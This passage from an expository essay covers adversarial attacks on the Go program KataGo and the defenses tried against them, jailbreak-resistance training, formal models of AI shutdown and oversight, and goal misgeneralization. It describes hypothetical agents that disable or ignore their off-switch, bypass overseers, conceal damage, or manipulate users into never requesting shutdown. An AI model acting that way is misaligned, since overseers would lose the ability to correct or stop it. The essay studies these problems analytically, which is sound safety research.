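The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search and takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, yet the attacker still won most of its games. More search helps because it can find the capture earlier, but until it does, KataGo relies on the network's mistaken estimates.

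The attacker is a weak enough player that human amateurs beat it. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, but people could learn the attack with far fewer resources. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, apparently without using the ring attack, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

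### What an exact equilibrium would have prevented

The guarantee for equilibrium players in zero-sum poker also applies to Go. A program that played an exact equilibrium strategy, and played Black and White equally often, would win at least half its games against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. KataGo lost 97% of its games to a program that amateurs can beat, so its strategy was far from equilibrium.

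An opponent can produce a ring position by changing only its own strategy, which is not true of the agent's last position in the honest-or-cheat game. A Nash equilibrium would therefore have ruled out KataGo's losses, but self-play did not find one.

As in poker, an equilibrium program may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. A program that loses fewer than half its games could therefore be in equilibrium even if some of those losses come from terrible moves.

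Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to Nash equilibrium. In one form, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Finding that reply means considering every strategy, including an attack on rings. KataGo's training, by contrast, only makes gradual improvements to the moves its copies already play. This produced excellent play in the kinds of positions those copies visited but did not guarantee good play elsewhere.

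### Training on the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks. It again won by capturing rings, in 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

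Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two others. They trained new attackers against each finished program, with these results:

| Defense | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
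| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had received over twice as much training on attack positions as the one from May. Its 65% loss rate at 4,096 visits is lower than the original 97%, but still too high for a program in equilibrium. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newer attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that built a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in most games.

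In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, KataGo gives up two stones where it could normally capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, where the repetition rule rarely matters. The attack takes only a few moves, so extra search defeats it more easily than it defeats a ring attack.

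For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits, and it still beat the earlier ones. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new attacker found a variation of the ring attack that changed the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it, and nine rounds did not exhaust these variations.

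Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighboring patches, might encourage a local way of counting that fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

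### Why the fixes cover so little

People find the ring attacks about equally easy to defend against and can usually apply the idea after a few examples, but the network needs far more examples. In the formula for how training in one state changes a network's output in another, the similarity term $K$ seems to be small between rings that people consider much the same.

Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in only one of them. A few of the values in the network's layer 26 differed sharply between the two positions, and training on attack positions had changed the network's response in those same places. The training seems to have altered how the network processes rings without teaching it a general rule about them.

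Wu said in the Go Magic interview that by March 2026 KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many special cases. The groups in a capturing race can have different numbers of liberties, share some of them, have large or small eyes, or depend on a fight elsewhere on the board. Ten such features with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations. Volunteers report positions that KataGo misreads for use in its training, as an interview in Lantz's *Go Lives* describes, but they can report only the errors they find.

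KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a mid-2026 announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those improvements are in ordinary games, and Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect a transformer to stop ring attacks without further training on them.

Training on attacks has produced a similar partial gain in language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. Two automated attacks that write readable prompts succeeded 45% and 49% of the time against the original model, but only 7% and 10% after this training. The success rate of an attack that does not need readable prompts fell less, from 62% to 25%. Training had focused on readable prompts, so here too protection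 was strongest near the states it covered.

### Whether higher costs are enough

A defense can be useful without stopping every attack. Tseng and colleagues think training on attack positions may narrow the range of attacks that work, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their experiments, emphasizes that new attacks take more computing to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues considered it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computing to be practical.

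The separately trained attacker in the table is the best evidence for this view. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly started winning at high levels of search too. So after nine rounds of defense, a KataGo that searched deeply was much safer against an attacker trained outside those rounds.

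The last attacker from the nine rounds, however, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had built on the eight attackers before it, and its total training took 26% as much computing as KataGo's. The defense did not slow down a new attacker at low levels of search. The separately trained attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. Human experts have also reproduced several of the newer attacks, so once someone has found an attack, everyone else may be able to use it with almost no computing.

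Blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. In the alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose generating many different attacks with less computing and training programs against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest programs that keep learning while attackers probe them. Such a program could learn to block each new attack, but only after facing it.

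## The off switch and an assistant that shares its user's goal

KataGo loses its rings because it lacks skill. It would defend them if its network detected the danger. Sharing the user's goal should help more in states that equilibrium never reaches if the agent understands them but nobody has set a reward or penalty for them. A principal has to attach incentives to particular situations in advance, but a preference over outcomes applies wherever those outcomes are possible.

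This argument is strongest in the honest-or-cheat game. If the agent has the principal's payoffs, it is honest under backward induction, and if the principal punished it for cheating, it would repair the damage. Its honesty no longer depends on the principal's threat, because honesty gives it the highest payoff in the game.

### Choosing afresh

The plan "be honest, but conceal if punished" is still part of a Nash equilibrium, however, and the agent's preference for repair makes no difference if it simply carries out a plan that it settled on at the start. Writing $V^\pi(s)$ for the payoff that plan $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward, a plan can be optimal in two senses:

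$$\text{from the start: } V^{\pi}(s_0)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}(s_0),\qquad \text{everywhere: } V^{\pi}(s)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}(s)\ \text{ for every } s.$$

Under Bellman's principle, a plan must be optimal from every position. The plan to conceal is optimal only from the start, because at the last position it yields −1 when 1 is available. An agent that compares its options again there will repair the damage, whatever it had planned.

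Models of shutdown often build this fresh choice in. In *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the agent sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, then picks the final action with the highest utility at that point. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown also assume backward induction, which some authors, including Binmore, reject as a rule for making choices over time.

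An agent that chooses afresh also needs sound beliefs. KataGo searches before every move but still misplays rings because its estimates there are wrong. In the cheating game, suppose the agent thinks an attempted repair will fail with probability $b$ and leave the principal with −4. The expected value of repair is then $1-5b$, so if $b$ is above 0.4, the agent conceals the damage because it believes this is better for the principal. If the repair would in fact have worked, the principal loses two points even though the agent shares its preferences completely.

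Finally, the agent's preferences have to cover the outcomes available in the new state. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that misalignment arises because no one can specify in advance a reward function that encourages the right behavior in every state, not because people and artificial agents are inherently in conflict. They compare this problem to the gaps in an incomplete contract.

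### An agent that does not mind the button

Shutdown is a hard case for these conditions because a switched-off agent can't finish any task. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that planned to defect would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that the AI values the explosion exactly as much as the alternative and has no reason to interfere with the detonator.

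Soares and colleagues work this out for an agent that acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Let $U_N$ be its utility function for normal operation, $U_S$ a utility function that rewards shutting down, and $a_1$ its first action. The agent maximizes $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where the compensation is

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1].$$

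Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, the human will press the button with probability 1/2, and disabling the button lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Without compensation, the agent expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 would instead make the agent press the button itself. With compensation, $f$ is 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not the human presses it, while disabling it is worth 9.

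The compensation depends only on the first action, so it doesn't affect what the agent prefers after a press. At that point the agent follows $U_S$ and shuts down. It behaves well in that state because it makes a new choice there.

Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximizer that is certain nobody will. Even if the button is pressed half the time, the agent plans as if the probability of a press were zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and list it among the effects that designers may deliberately seek.

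The agent therefore has no reason to keep shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Software that ignores the shutdown button gives a normal-operation value of 10, and software that obeys it gives 9.99. If someone presses the button and the machines keep running, $U_S$ is −1,000. The agent still picks the software that ignores the button, because $f$ rises to 1,010 and offsets the whole loss.

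The agent may also have a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

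Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a related weakness in a simple version of indifference, which calculates the compensation only once the agent reaches a state where the human can press the button. The agent lets the human switch it off if avoiding that state would slightly lower its payoff, but it avoids the state if doing so brings even a slight gain, for instance from reusing the button's parts.

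Causal indifference, a design that Taylor proposed in 2016 and Carey and Everitt (2023) describe in *Human Control*, fixes some of these problems. The agent evaluates its actions as if someone outside its control had set the button. Building the arm no longer helps, because the coin lands heads half the time even if the button stays unpressed. The agent also prepares for shutdown. If it gives the two settings equal weight, software that ignores the button is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495, and software that obeys it is worth about 5. However, the agent still has no reason to keep the human properly informed, so the human may not know when to press the button.

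Carey and Everitt also define obedience in two ways that separate reached states from unreached ones. Let $H=0$ mean that the human requests shutdown and $S=0$ that the system shuts down. Full obedience is

$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,$$

where "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, even if it would never have come up on its own. Obedience "on distribution" requires only $P(S\neq 0, H=0)=0$, meaning that the system never actually refuses a request. A chatbot that manipulates its user into never asking it to stop is obedient on distribution, even if it would ignore every request. This is the same gap as in the plan to be honest but conceal.

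The weaker kind of obedience is still enough to benefit the user on average. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system benefits its user in expectation if it also makes sure the user asks for shutdown whenever that is needed and can always shut down without doing harm on average. Their proof uses obedience only in situations that occur with positive probability. An expected benefit, like Nash equilibrium, doesn't rule out a system that would refuse to shut down in a situation that never arises.

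A newer proposal, related to indifference, removes the agent's preferences between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents did nearly as well as possible for any given running time, but chose at random between running for a short time and a long time. Thorstad objects that this can forfeit a lot of coins, since the agents keep randomizing however many more a longer run would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss.

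### Deferring to someone who knows more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a reason to value its off switch. Their robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to both of them, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

| | Human presses the off switch | Human allows the action |
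|---|---|---|
| Robot proposes the action | 0 | $U$ |
| Robot acts at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without the human's help, the robot can get $E[U]$ by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The value of deferring is the difference:

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

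This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action's utility $U$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. Deferring is worth 6, because the human stops the action in the bad cases. The robot would give up as much as 3.2 in utility to keep its off switch working, while Armstrong's indifferent agent would give up nothing. The difference comes from what the robot learns about $U$ when the human presses the switch. If a random process pressed the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to act.

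Human error reduces the advantage. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$6(1-e)-3.2e=6-9.2e.$$

At an error rate $e$ of 10%, deferring to the human is worth 5.08, still well above the 2.8 from bypassing the switch. The two values are equal when $e$ is 3.2/9.2, or about 35%, and above that rate the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

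They also study humans who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the action's value. The other is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of human irrationality and likewise finds that deference depends on whose judgment the robot trusts more.

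The robot reaches the same conclusion if it waits until the human asks it to stop and then chooses afresh. With an error rate of 10%, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the action is harmful from 40% to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1}\approx86\%.$$

Continuing would now be worth about −5.4, so the robot stops. It should stop whenever $3.2(1-e) > 6e$, which again means an error rate $e$ below about 35%. In this case the robot makes the same choice whether it plans ahead or decides afresh after the request, because it had considered a request possible from the beginning and knew what it would mean.

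Thorstad uses this idea to answer Thornley, who proved that under certain conditions an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop, and compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about human preferences may also dislike defying a request, regardless of the consequences. The reply is sound for agents that care about human preferences and take requests seriously as evidence.

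### What the robot has to believe

Overconfidence can destroy the incentive to defer, even in a robot with the right goal. Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but the robot believes there is only a 1% chance that the action is harmful. It estimates that acting is worth 9.82 and that deferring to a human with error rate $e$ is worth $9.9-9.98e$. It therefore bypasses any human who makes mistakes more than about 0.8% of the time, even though it should defer at error rates up to 35%.

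Carey considers an error in the robot's program. An action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the program makes the robot value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty robot takes the action and ignores an order to shut down, because every value it considers possible is better than stopping. The error coincides with the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the good cases can make up for. The robot assigns no probability to its program being wrong, so it can't treat the order as evidence of an error.

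Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagined an agent designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. Such an agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist when its programmers tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty covers only the possibilities they thought to include.

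Carey suggests a shutdown command that the robot cannot overrule. In the sign-error example, this lets the human earn 0.9 on average, but the protection fails if the robot can avoid the states where the command works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it bad at judging which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

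The robot may also have another way to find out what the human wants. If it could disable the switch, learn $U$ for itself without losing any payoff and decide alone, it would get 6, compared with 5.08 from deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning, or may not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

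Even a robot with sound beliefs may be right not to defer if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Each combination of versions is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

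| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code and does best to let it run only on a version 2.0 computer, for an average payoff of 1. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and to ask about version 2.0 code, which might crash the computer. This raises the average payoff to 1.75.

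Telling the user more solves the problem if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, because the user can then make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can backfire, because giving the user more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often. They also note that asking must carry no penalty. In the example with $U$, the robot would stop asking if each question carried a penalty of more than 3.2.

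In the file-deletion game, the user benefits when the assistant doesn't ask, so not asking is consistent with shared preferences. Willingness to be switched off is therefore an imperfect test of whether an assistant shares its user's preferences. An assistant that bypasses its user may know something the user doesn't, or it may have a different goal, and the user often lacks the information to tell which.

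### When the goals match only roughly

The off-switch robot has exactly the human's goal, but a real assistant's goal will at best be close to its user's. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) work out how much harm a small difference can do. They add a layer of oversight to an agent that is already trained. At each step the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct the agent only if the agent asks.

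If the agent and the human have the same reward, a switch from "ask" to "play" that benefits the agent must also benefit the human. Overman and Bayati extend this to games where the two rewards differ but a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. The extension also requires that the human doesn't benefit simply from the agent asking more often.

For rewards that match only approximately, suppose that at every state and for every action, the agent's reward and the human's both lie within $\kappa$ of some common reward. The two can then differ by up to $2\kappa$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. If switching from "ask" to "play" in one state doesn't lower the agent's total discounted reward, it lowers the human's by at most

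$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof compares each player's total with the total under the common reward. A gap of at most $\kappa$ per step adds up to at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and there are four such gaps, one for each of the two players before and after the switch. The result is stated for a single switch with the human's policy held fixed, but the same steps work for any change of policy that doesn't lower the agent's total.

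If the common reward is between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, the human can lose at most 4. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the limit is 40, and at 0.25 it reaches 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The human can lose as much as the bound allows. For example, if asking gives the agent $-\kappa$ and the human $\kappa$ per step, while playing gives them $-\kappa$ and $-3\kappa$, the agent is indifferent and may play, in which case the human loses $4\kappa$ at every step.

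For unreached states, the important assumption is that the agent's and the human's rewards match for every action in every state. Suppose their rewards are identical in all familiar states but differ by 1 in a single state that the agent reaches only by acting alone. Then $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the bound is useless. Close agreement in familiar states can't establish the bound, because the bound assumes close agreement in all the other states too.

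Overman and Bayati tested the oversight layer on a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The agent and its overseer shared one reward, which penalized entering lava and each use of "ask" or "oversee." Violations occurred in about 15% of test runs at first and fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The two had to learn safe behavior near the lava through practice, even though they shared a reward from the start. In a second experiment, language models played both roles in scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. After training, the agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the average reward also rose on scenarios not used in training. No human overseers took part.

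Whether an agent that shares its user's goal in familiar states also shares it in new ones depends on how training shapes the agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramár, whose 2023 argument Thorstad examines, assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behavior in the states it visited. An agent might then enter a new state where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. If its reward function favors shutdown, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state it can keep returning to would make a patient enough agent prefer to avoid shutdown. Both functions are equally consistent with training, so they are equally likely. If there are nine states the agent can keep returning to, the chance that it favors shutdown is at most about one in ten.

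Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability. Under that assumption, a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake, because it had never encountered one. Current models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. The objection is convincing, because equal probability describes a table in which some entries were never updated much better than a network that uses the same weights for every state. But KataGo's network also generalizes, and it treats some rings very differently from others that people consider much the same. Training therefore constrains an agent's preferences in unfamiliar states, but those preferences may still differ from the user's.

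## Maze agents whose training fits more than one goal

The main objection to relying on shared preferences in unreached states is that an agent learns its preferences in the states it visits. If two goals produce the same behavior in every state visited during training, we cannot tell which one the agent has learned, even from a perfect training record. The agent may then competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones is a different failure, because the program still plays to win.

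### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained programs handle new levels. The player starts at the far left of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels until they reliably reached the coin. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random in an accessible spot. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

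Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested an agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in the way. The difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping up and down against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. But Langosco and colleagues' agents collected somewhat more coins than a player unable to see the coins would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced them.

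The training reward was correct, since it paid for the coin and for nothing else. But on the training levels it might as well have paid for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues write out both reward functions:

$$R_{\text{coin}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{when the agent first gets the coin}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{end}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{when the agent first reaches the right end}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

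On a training level, both events happen at the same moment. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$ under reward function $R$. Then for every policy, good or bad,

$$V^{R_{\text{coin}}}(\pi;\theta)=V^{R_{\text{end}}}(\pi;\theta)\quad\text{on every training level }\theta.$$

The average scores over all training levels are therefore equal too, and so are their derivatives with respect to the network's weights. If the designers had swapped one reward for the other and kept the same random draws, every update would have been identical. More levels of the same kind would not have changed this. But on a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, an agent that runs under the ledge to the end scores 0 under $R_{\text{coin}}$ and 1 under $R_{\text{end}}$.

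Other goals fit the training levels equally well, such as touching the tall wall behind the coin. To test for that goal, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to touch the wall.

The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have given the wrong answer.

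### Many goals for the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that this problem always has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero in every state makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any behavior.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a coin and Armstrong and colleagues gave 1, but multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best on any level. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, whose 2016 analysis Langosco and colleagues summarize, call this representational unidentifiability. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, where the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behavior in some other situation. A reward for reaching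 the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are an example. Watching the agent for longer in the same situations cannot resolve this second kind of ambiguity, but watching it in different ones may.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other situations, with very bad results by the intended standard. The proof assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training situations, and that pursuing the unintended goal would lead to such results somewhere else. CoinRun meets a stricter condition than the proof requires, because its two rewards give equal scores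 even to bad policies in training.

The result shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is. Real training doesn't treat all optimal agents alike, as Thorstad also objected. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor goals that are simpler than the intended one or that the agent achieves more often. In one of their mazes, agents earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

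### What behavior does reveal

An observer may be unable to predict an agent even when its goal is known exactly, because its beliefs also matter. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an agent's record narrows down its choices in a changed environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. The following five types of patient, all equally common, would produce the results seen in training:

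| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | No recovery | Recovery |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No recovery | Recovery |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Recovery | No recovery |
| 4 | Healthy | Recovery | Recovery |
| 5 | Unhealthy | No recovery | No recovery |

Treatment 1 works for three types out of five and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that makes blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy.

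The AI might believe that treatment 1 would now work for everyone except type 2, and treatment 0 only for type 4. It would then expect 80% of patients to recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so it would choose treatment 1. Or it might believe that treatment 0 would work for everyone except type 1, and treatment 1 only for types 1 and 4. It would then expect 80% to recover with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1, so it would switch to treatment 0. Both sets of beliefs fit every result in training, and in both cases the AI wants the patient to recover.

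The possible range follows from what the record leaves out. Let $p$ be the share of training patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. Let $h_1$ be the share of all patients who would have healthy blood pressure and recover if everyone got treatment 1, and $h_0$ the corresponding share for treatment 0. The treatments don't affect blood pressure in this example, so the advantage $\Delta$ that the AI expects from treatment 1 satisfies

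$$h_1-h_0-(1-p)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;h_1-h_0+(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is 0.4, $h_1$ is 0.4 and $h_0$ is 0.2, so $\Delta$ can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90% of training patients had healthy blood pressure, with $h_1$ at 0.7 and $h_0$ at 0.5, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1.

If no training patient had healthy blood pressure, $p$, $h_1$ and $h_0$ would all be zero and the range would run from −1 to 1, which excludes no possible value. How much can be known about a state again depends on the probability of visiting it. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, so by the same reasoning, the agent's behavior in training doesn't determine what it would choose on a level where the coin is elsewhere.

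These bounds depend on several assumptions. The AI maximizes expected utility according to a causal model of the world, and the observer knows what it is maximizing. Its beliefs about what each treatment does in training are correct, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding. It must also have tried both treatments in training, and it must know what the second drug does. Weakening the assumptions widens the range:

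| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs and a known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs that may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A private goal that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Correct beliefs, but an unspecified change in what determines blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

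The bounds cover every world model that fits the record, even strange ones, so someone who knew which models networks tend to learn could probably predict more. Bellot and colleagues also show that the range narrows if the AI has correct beliefs about several training environments, which is a reason to choose those environments carefully.

### Searching for the levels that separate goals

The simplest way to fix the agents' failure in CoinRun is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also prevented the failure by varying the coin's position.

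This works if the designers know what to vary. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster, which put it in a situation missing from its training, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training with episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

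Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have a program search for the missing levels. It looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. For the poker programs, regret compared actions at one information set. Here it is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score that the agent's policy can expect:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

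Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the mouse has learned to go to that corner. Without discounting, its regret is 0 on levels where the cheese is in the corner and 1 on a level where it misses cheese it could have reached.

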